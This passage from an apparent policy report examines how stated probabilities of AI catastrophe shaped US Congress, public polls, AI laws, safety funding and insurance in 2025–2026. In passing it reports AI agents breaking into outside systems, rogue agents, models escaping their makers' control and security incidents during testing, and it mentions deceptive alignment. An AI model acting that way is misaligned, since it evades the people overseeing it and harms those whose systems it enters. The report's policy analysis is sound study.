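A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can forecast the risk, the pair cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Distrusting an estimate should lead someone to lower it, but not to zero. For example, a legislator who sees a one in ten chance that the AI experts' 3% is right, and otherwise no risk, should put the risk at 0.3%, close to the superforecasters' figure.

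Narayanan and Kapoor's defence is mainly political. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, so those who want restrictions must defend their high estimates. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before banning the open release of AI models, for example, but a much weaker reason to oppose cheap precautions that restrict hardly anyone.

Karger defends publishing forecasts because policymakers already rely on them, usually without stating them. A legislator who can point to 3% or 0.38% and explain why she thinks it is wrong is easier to argue with than one who just feels that the risk is small. Grace makes a similar case and adds that her surveys disproved the claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, a finding that hardly depends on the exact figure. She recommends treating the results as rough estimates that call for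 more careful analysis, while Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore such surveys. Neither position supports using 5% in a budget calculation, but Grace's is stronger because a rough estimate can at least show where more analysis is needed.

Another reader of the essay raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. To decide how much to spend on prevention, a government needs to know the probability of disaster without it. For an asteroid, that is the chance of impact if nobody tries to deflect it. For AI, "no prevention" is hard to define because companies try to keep their systems under control as part of making a usable product. A p(doom) therefore includes the speaker's guess about how much others will do to prevent disaster. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel doubted that a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold because they expected smaller disasters to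 lead to protective rules first. A legislator who opposed such rules because the stated risk was low would undermine an assumption behind that estimate.

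## What AI risk numbers have done to public opinion and regulation

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had worked at the company for four months and gave up his equity when he left. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

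Only Hubinger gave a probability, and his 10% was not unusually high. In 2023 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had given 10–25% for a broader catastrophe, so the size of the number can't explain why these warnings drew so much attention. Coxon had given up money to make his warning, which made it harder to dismiss as marketing, and people still employed at the company publicly agreed with him. Solender's article quotes Hubinger's belief that AI could kill everyone but leaves out the 10%, and none of the politicians in it mentions a probability. That looks like probability neglect, though a politician who had never taken the risk seriously might reasonably care more that insiders took it seriously than whether they meant 5% or 10%.

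By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI, Reuters reported. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had already co-sponsored a bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems, was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

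President Trump said on 10 September that he had no such concerns. Four days later he called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the fear of extinction was overstated. He argued that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Republican Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted regulation to start with the industry.

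The doubters included both Republicans and a senior House Democrat, who told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Stating a higher probability can make a warning less persuasive to a listener like this.

### What Congress had passed by December

Members of Congress had plenty of proposals to choose from:

| Main sponsors | What the bill would do |
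|---|---|
| Obernolte, Franklin and Trahan | Require risk assessments, audits and incident reports from large developers, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control |
| Lieu and Moran | Require a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
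| Kennedy | Require a kill switch |
| Sanders and Casar | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |

Some of this work predated the warnings. The first bill, the FRONTIER Act, dates from 23 July (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley proposals (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

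When the warnings came, the House had only four working days left before the November midterms. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the election was essentially gone. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass by then was a weak one on electricity costs. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had confirmed that their negotiations over a bipartisan safety bill had stalled.

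By early December, Congress had not enacted a federal safety standard for advanced AI. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thought the Democrats' strong midterm results could lead to one. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes what the party hoped to do next.

Three months, including an election recess, is too little time to judge whether a warning can produce a law. The Dutch, for example, passed their Delta Act five years after a flood that killed more than 1,800 people. Still, party leaders kept to their timetable despite a stated probability of more than 10% and requests from dozens of their colleagues to change it.

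The federal government had already acted more forcefully in June. According to Scribner's *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), the Commerce Department made Anthropic take two of its most advanced models offline, and the White House set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. Hubinger published his number three months later, so it cannot have prompted either step.

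### Polls before and after

Americans' expectations of how AI would affect their daily lives worsened in the year before the warnings but showed no clear change after them. Quinnipiac University asked in March and again in September, using the same wording, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% expected more harm in March, up from 44% in April 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the September figure at 53%, a fall within the margin of error.

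However, the question is about daily life, and someone who reads that AI might kill everyone can still expect it to be useful this year. Quinnipiac's more relevant result is that 73% of Americans in September were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The March poll had no equivalent question, but 80% of respondents said they were concerned about AI in general. Because the questions differ, the gap between the two figures is not evidence that the warnings reassured people.

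YouGov has asked for several years whether people are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the latest results with those from 2023:

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

The first poll was taken nearly three years before the warnings, so the warnings can have caused only part of the liberals' 19-point rise. YouGov had already found overall concern increasing during 2025. In early 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" causing the end of the human race. That survey is not a clean baseline either, because "a technology" could also mean nuclear weapons.

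The gap between liberals and conservatives is more informative. In a poll taken two weeks after the warnings, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Yet liberals and conservatives could read the same stated probabilities, and in 2023 they were about equally worried. When Redfin showed house hunters flood scores, people in Republican and Democratic counties responded alike. A buyer can use a flood score to choose a house without taking a political position. Acting on a p(doom) means supporting or opposing regulation, so people may well judge the number by who is repeating it.

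Even a perfect pair of polls from March and late September could not isolate the effect of the warnings, because other events that summer could also have changed opinion. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into outside computer systems. Scribner reports that OpenAI rewrote its safety rules after one such incident, which involved swarms of rogue agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had temporarily halted some development over safety concerns, and in July both supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown. Quinnipiac's September release mentions recent warnings about rogue agents as background to the poll.

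These incidents may well have worried people more than Hubinger's percentage did. In his research on flood insurance, Gallagher found that people respond strongly to news of actual disasters, and the hacking of a company is an actual event. A pollster who asked YouGov's question in the first week of September and again in the third could have ruled out most of the summer's incidents as the cause of any change between the two polls. The polls still couldn't have isolated the effect of the percentage, because people heard it together with a resignation and a claim that everyone might die.

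The September polls do show that most people wanted AI development to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. People were also more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%), although the Anthropic researchers had warned about the second danger.

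### Experiments on AI risk messages

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the effects of events around it. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants were randomly assigned to read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described harms it already causes, such as bias, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which people remained much more worried about. Some critics had feared that talk of extinction would distract people from those harms.

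Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiment is the best evidence that warnings of catastrophe can change opinion, because random assignment rules out a hacking scandal or an election as the cause. But reading a few headlines in a survey is different from following a story for weeks, and they measured concern, which need not lead to support for any particular law. They also compared different kinds of story but did not vary the stated probability.

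A smaller, more casual study tested individual arguments. About 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, then estimated it again. Their estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. After reading, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

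Some of that movement was noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set it to the same spot twice. One of the 11 arguments was a decoy about how much AI might contribute to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling reason to think that AI threatens humanity.

The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising estimates, and people who read it tended to lower theirs. The text included the experts' estimate of around 5%. A reader whose own guess was 11% may have been anchored by that figure, or may have sensibly deferred to people who know more. Campaigners often cite the experts' 5% to alarm the public, but this result suggests that it can reassure anyone who started higher.

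Rebuttals seemed to matter too. In an early round with 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. The sample is too small to establish much, but real warnings also meet rebuttals, as Hubinger's did from Johnson and Trump.

Kestin and Soares (2026) report a much larger shift in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after. They estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

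The median's rise from 50% to 70%, using the middle of each range, overstates the change. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, and the mean rose by only six points. The median rose by 20 points because the middle answer moved up one range, and each range was 20 points wide.

The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The event had no control group, the speaker and the moderator ran the survey themselves, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. More usefully, they found that the shift depended on how much people already knew. Nine of the 15 who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described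 experts raised theirs and two lowered them. If this holds elsewhere, warnings move newcomers most, and a second warning should move them less than the first.

No published experiment appears to have randomly given people different probabilities of an AI catastrophe and measured how much prevention they would support. Researchers could easily run one by telling three groups that experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, 3% or 10%, and giving a fourth group the same text without a number. If all four groups wanted the same policies, the debate over whose p(doom) is right would have little bearing on what the public will accept. The earlier experiments on electric shocks and cancer risks suggest that the differences between the groups would be small.

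### Thinking extinction likely without making it a priority

Many voters say that AI will probably destroy humanity but give the issue little weight when they vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

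That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, or roughly 7% of those who expected it. About 5% of other voters ranked AI highly. These percentages are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or zero. Either way, voters who thought AI would probably end the human race were hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue.

The question allowed only two answers, so leaving AI out doesn't show that a voter doesn't care about it. A voter who can't pay her rent may choose prices and health care and still want the government to do something about AI. When a question about AI doesn't make people choose between issues, they readily agree that it matters. Kestin and Soares cite a national poll from July 2023 in which 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though they could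 agree without giving up another issue.

Some of the 27% may also not believe what they told the pollster. College graduates' estimates of the same risk fell sharply when they answered in odds instead of percentages, so many people seem to have no settled view. People who answer "likely" may be expressing a bad feeling about AI more than a forecast. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. He points out that voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries but did not oppose a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. One of his colleagues worried that only a crisis would make the issue matter to voters. That would resemble the way people buy flood insurance after a flood.

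The September poll could also be consistent with this. In it, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival, yet the party leaders in Congress evidently did not expect to lose the election over the issue. Legislators who want to be re-elected have little reason to respond to a belief that doesn't change votes.

### Whether fear without a remedy makes people look away

The communication researcher Kim Witte offered another explanation in 1992, in a model built mainly around health campaigns. In her model, people who hear a frightening message first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems trivial. Otherwise, they consider whether the recommended response works and whether they could carry it out. People who believe both try to reduce the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying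 the threat or attacking the person who raised it.

A stated probability of extinction seems likely to produce this last reaction. Hubinger's message presented the most severe threat possible and gave the public nothing to do about it. Witte's model would explain why so many voters expect extinction yet put the subject aside, and perhaps why some politicians attacked the people who delivered such messages.

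The evidence for this is thin. The model applies only to people whom the message has frightened, and Trump said he had no concerns, so his "hoax" remark is weak evidence for it even though it looks like denial. Someone who dismisses a claim because they find it implausible isn't managing fear. Voters who leave AI out of their top two issues might be avoiding a frightening subject, or they might have more urgent problems, and the poll results fit both explanations.

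The September polls are evidence against the idea that frightened people reject remedies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. At least 59% of respondents must therefore have held both views, which is at least four in five of those who were concerned. Fear had not made these people deny the problem, but they could still be avoiding it in daily life, since answering a pollster's question takes less effort than following a bill through Congress.

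Continued use of AI isn't good evidence of denial either. One person who gives up a chatbot has no effect on the risk of extinction, so a frightened person may as well keep using it. The share of Americans who use AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026, while more Americans came to expect harm from it. In Britain, too, concern about AI doesn't seem to stop regular use, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

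Research on health messages supports a milder version of Witte's account. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples and found that frightening messages generally changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction. The effect was larger when the message included advice on what to do. They found no circumstances in which such messages backfired, unlike the older review that worried Slovic and colleagues when they wrote about seat belts. A warning without a remedy is therefore likely to achieve less, but it probably doesn't drive most people away.

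Health campaigns usually recommend something a person can do alone, such as stopping smoking. With AI, people would have to believe that a law or treaty could work and that their support would help bring it about. Opponents of regulation often attack this belief rather than the probability. Johnson's argument about China implies that an American pause would sacrifice an advantage without removing the danger. Scribner describes the same problem between companies, where everyone may be safer if all of them slow down, but a company that pauses alone falls behind. A voter who accepts these arguments could put p(doom) at 50% and still see no point in supporting a moratorium.

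An experiment could test Witte's account directly with four groups. Two would read that the risk is 10% and two that it is 0.1%. Within each pair, one group would also read about a workable remedy, such as an international agreement that inspectors could verify. If Witte is right, the remedy should matter more at 10% than at 0.1%, and the group that reads about a 10% risk without a remedy should be the most inclined to avoid the subject. The researchers would need to measure something that takes effort, such as writing to a member of Congress, because almost everyone supports safety standards when doing so takes no effort.

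### Probability in AI law

Lawmakers who regulate AI have mostly done so without using a number for the chance of disaster. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest by defining risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is close to an expected loss. But no one has to calculate an expected loss to find out which rules apply. The Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. It also presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception.

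The number of operations is a stand-in for danger, and a regulator can check it. Two companies whose staff give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of 26 have the same duties if their models are the same size. But computing power may be a poor guide to risk, since a small model that is good at designing viruses could be more dangerous than a large one that isn't. A voluntary code of practice under the Act asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks, but it accepts estimates in words as well as numbers.

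California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, aims to prevent "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm to more than 50 people or of $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't specify how likely the harm must be as a percentage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in 2025 after what The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* calls a "years-long lobbying battle". It requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit such risks and to report serious incidents.

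The threshold of 50 people is far below the harm the Anthropic researchers warned about. Human extinction would kill 160 million times as many people, but both fall into the same legal category. This lets a legislator who thinks extinction is absurd vote for the law because of cyberattacks or biological weapons, so supporters never had to settle whose p(doom) was right. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach at the federal level. Its requirements depend on the size of the developer, and a summary from its sponsors mentions assessments of catastrophic risk but gives no maximum acceptable level.

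The European and Californian AI laws would not apply to any more models if every researcher at Anthropic adopted Hubinger's 10% risk estimate. Under the American flood programme, by contrast, a house becomes subject to new building and insurance rules if its official yearly flood risk rises from 0.9% to 1.1%.

### Thresholds for capabilities and thresholds for risk

AI companies' safety frameworks also don't state an acceptable chance of disaster. In most, the company names dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards once a model has one. For example, one threshold in the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Testers can look for that ability by giving a model tasks or by comparing people who use the model with people who don't.

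In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare these capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which directly limit how much risk is acceptable. For example, a model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack of a given size by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because a model's abilities matter only if they lead to harm. But nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably enough to base daily decisions on it. They therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model.

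Suppose a government decides that a model may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major biological attack. If 20 groups a year would attempt one, the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 20,000. The company then has to set its capability threshold at the level of ability where a model gives that much help. If 200 groups would try, the limit for each falls to 1 in 200,000, and the company has to add its safeguards at a lower level of ability. Laboratory tests can measure how much a model helps a novice but not how many groups would try, and a tenfold error in that number would make the limit for each group wrong by a factor of ten and put the threshold at the wrong level.

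When the Dutch set their dike standards, they also chose a tolerable risk first and then worked out what each dike needed, but they had decades of water records to work from. An AI company that sets a capability threshold without first choosing a tolerable risk can still tell whether a model has crossed it, but can't tell whether the threshold is in the right place or whether a stricter one would be worth the cost.

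Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears it. A Dutch water authority cannot relax the standard for its own dikes, but AI companies still write their own frameworks and can revise them. OpenAI revised its framework after the Hugging Face incident and added safeguards, but no law would have stopped it from removing safeguards instead.

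## What AI risk numbers have done to funding and insurance

Donors can use a probability of catastrophe more directly than lawmakers have, because they must decide how to divide limited money between AI safety and other causes. The Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tied its giving to such a number more closely than any other donor.

### Prizes for changing a probability

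In September 2022, Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, published his own probabilities and offered prizes for analysis that changed them. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with economic effects as large as those of systems that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it to |
|---|---|---|---|
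| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The 15% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, so Beckstead's overall estimate was lower. He described the yearly chance of AGI as falling steadily to about half its starting level by 2100. If the total chance by 2100 is 60%, this implies a 20% chance by 2043, which matches his own figure, and about 42% by 2070. Multiplying 42% by 15% gives roughly a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe. By the same calculation, the $500,000 thresholds of 7% and 35% become about 3% and 15%.

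Beckstead wrote that better answers would change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". He rewarded only large changes because they would have clearer consequences for the fund's work. Under the expected-value rule, a fall in the estimated risk from 15% to 13% would justify spending about an eighth less on measures that remove a fixed share of the risk. Beckstead's thresholds suggest the fund would have ignored a change that small. He didn't say how much money would move if someone reached a threshold.

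To check the fund's own judges, Beckstead planned a panel of superforecasters who could recommend prizes that the fund had refused. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Even if they had thought AGI only 20% likely by then, their chance of extinction given AGI would have been 1.9%, below the 3% that would have earned the largest prize. The comparison is loose because Beckstead's question also covered disasters short of extinction, but such a panel might well have favored a much lower probability than the fund's.

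FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, before the contest closed. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. As a result, nobody found out whether a new probability would have redirected the grants.

### A contest that sceptics won

Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder backed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, opened its own contest in March 2023 and received 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) listed six winners, who shared $225,000. One winning entry was titled "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default". Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

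Some readers concluded that the funder now thought AI less dangerous. Schukraft replied in the comments on the forum copy of *Announcing the Winners* that the entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He explained that the judges had looked for the best challenges to their own view, so sceptical winners were to be expected. He also said the organization had no single view of the risk.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since spent far more on AI safety. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Part of the growth came from a larger overall budget. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that total giving rose by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion. But AI safety funding more than doubled that year, while the rest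 must have grown by roughly 30%, so AI safety's share of the total also rose.

The head of its AI safety grants explains the increase without giving a probability of catastrophe. The main reason given is the speed of AI progress. Many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and the grantmaker has shortened its own forecast because models have become more capable, AI agents can write software and AI companies' revenue is growing rapidly. The other reason is an expected wave of new donations, which safety organizations will need time to prepare for.

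Expecting advanced AI sooner raises the yearly risk, even for someone whose p(doom) stays the same, so Coefficient Giving may be privately reasoning with probabilities. But the evidence it cites is AI models' capabilities and revenue, which anyone could observe without surveying experts.

A higher published probability might not raise the funder's spending much in the short run. The funder says that staff time is its main constraint, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. In response, it has simplified approvals so that a typical grant needs active agreement from only one person besides the investigator. One grant, $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, came 12 days after the first conversation.

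### A few donors and two small institutes

Other donors are also giving more. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists 11 funders whose grants add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving. The totals are rough and count some money twice because some funders give to others. The bulletin dates from the summer, so donors had planned to triple their giving before Evan Hubinger published his 10% estimate in September.

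Governments usually pay for protection that everyone shares, but in AI safety a few rich donors outspend the British and American government institutes by about 20 to 1. These donors' beliefs about the risk therefore affect current spending far more than the public's beliefs do.

Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023 to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI by testing what new models could do. This purpose did not depend on a stated chance of disaster. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* similarly describes the institute's work as understanding the "capabilities and impacts" of advanced AI. In October 2025 DSIT, the science and technology department that runs it, planned to cut the institute's budget from £66 million to £60 million a year until 2030 while maintaining its existing work (DSIT 2025).

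A year later the government changed course and announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money would raise the institute's budget by half if spread over the same four years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the decision to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing.

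The incidents are a more likely cause than the warnings from Anthropic's researchers six weeks earlier, though ministers knew of both. HM Treasury justified the package by citing cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats, and gave no probability of catastrophe. It also put £165 million into biosecurity and £130 million into two cyber-defence programmes. This spending would help more against people who misuse AI than against the loss of control that Hubinger had in mind.

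The American counterpart has had less money and a less settled purpose. President Biden's administration set it up in 2023 after an executive order on AI that called for tests of dangerous capabilities. It has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget before the increase, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is less than the official value of a statistical life, which is the value placed on preventing one expected death.

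The administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting its parent agency's laboratory funding by 14%, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation from the agency. The stated aims were American "technological and marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors and testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. House members who wrote in support of the agency also stressed keeping the country's lead (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

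Both documents predate the September warnings, and by early December Congress had still not settled the budget. Temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026). President Trump responded to reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control by asking companies for "tremendous self-policing" and commissioning a report on the risks, ABC News found, but the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

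### What $1.9 billion would have to achieve

Adding the two institutes' existing budgets to the donors' plans gives about $1.9 billion for 2026. The expected-value rule can show how effective that money must be. The table values each American life at $14.2 million, as before, and shows the spending that would be justified if it removed a given share of the risk of extinction:

| Share of the risk removed | Justified spending at 0.38% | Justified spending at 10% |
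|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $17.8 billion | $469 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.8 billion | $46.9 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $178 million | $4.7 billion |

If a year's spending removes a thousandth of the risk, even someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% should want about nine times as much spending. If it removes one part in 10,000, that person should think the present total is about right, while someone who puts the risk at 10% would want 25 times as much. The two disagree about whether to expand or cut spending only if the work is even less effective. If it removes one part in 100,000, the person at 0.38% would cut nine tenths of the spending, and the person at 10% would more than double it.

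Nobody has measured which row of the table is correct. The table also leaves out everyone outside the United States and ignores discounting, which matters for the 0.38% because much of that risk may lie decades away. Even if the total spending pays for itself, the next billion dollars might not. Charles Jones's model justified budgets of several per cent of GDP because he assumed that money could remove a large part of the risk. The present $1.9 billion is less than 0.01% of American GDP.

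### What the companies spend

The largest omission from the total is AI developers' own spending on safety. A company with a $10 billion research budget that devoted 2% of it to safety would spend $200 million, more than twice what the two government institutes get. Outsiders have no comparable figures for the shares that companies actually devote to safety. They would also have to decide what counts as safety spending, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

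A company may not keep a public promise to devote a set share of its resources to AI safety. In July 2023, OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team responsible, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. That same year, Yoshua Bengio and two dozen other researchers called in the journal *Science* for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

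### Whether warnings attract investors

Some critics argue that talk of extinction works as advertising. Saying that a technology could kill everyone implies that it is very powerful, and investors may focus more on the power than on the danger.

The early history of the industry partly supports them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, had helped the AI company DeepMind get funded and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for one of the safety funds in the bulletin, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the foundation now called Macroscopic also fund AI safety, and they invested in the same round. FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022, many times what the Future Fund could have paid in prizes.

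These investors may have wanted the most careful developer to succeed, so their investment isn't evidence that warnings impress people who care only about profit. Later investors could see sales figures, and revenue growth is a simpler explanation for their interest.

One of the winning essays in Open Philanthropy's contest offers indirect evidence about investors in general. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that people who expect either enormous growth or extinction have little reason to save, so long-term interest rates should rise if markets believe in either. Rates in early 2023 were too low to reflect such a belief. A commenter on *Announcing the Winners* rejected the argument, and bond traders may have been wrong. But if the essay is right, the warnings had not persuaded markets that AI would transform the world, and the advertising theory depends on their having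 done so.

A direct test would compare a developer's value just before and just after a warning. Up to 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic raised money in private rounds months apart, and new models came out between rounds, so their valuations can't isolate the effect of a warning. The claim is plausible for the first investors but weak for the far larger sums invested later.

Money from AI developers can also fund safety work. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. If OpenAI's value rises, the foundation can give more, even if estimates of the risk stay the same.

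### Why insurers are leaving AI out

Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so their prices could be a useful check on stated probabilities. Many have preferred not to set a price for AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use such exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

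Insurers gave two main reasons: they find AI systems too opaque to predict, and they fear that one fault could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. For example, an insurer might have 10,000 customers, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $1 million through an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never receive more than 25. If all the customers use the same model and any failure affects them all at once, the insurer has a 0.1% chance each year of paying $10 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but only the independent failures are easy to insure.

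The insurers were worried about bad advice from chatbots and faulty software, and they had no reliable probability for these losses. Neither reason depends on anyone's p(doom). In experiments, insurers also charge more when a probability is ambiguous.

### Making developers buy cover

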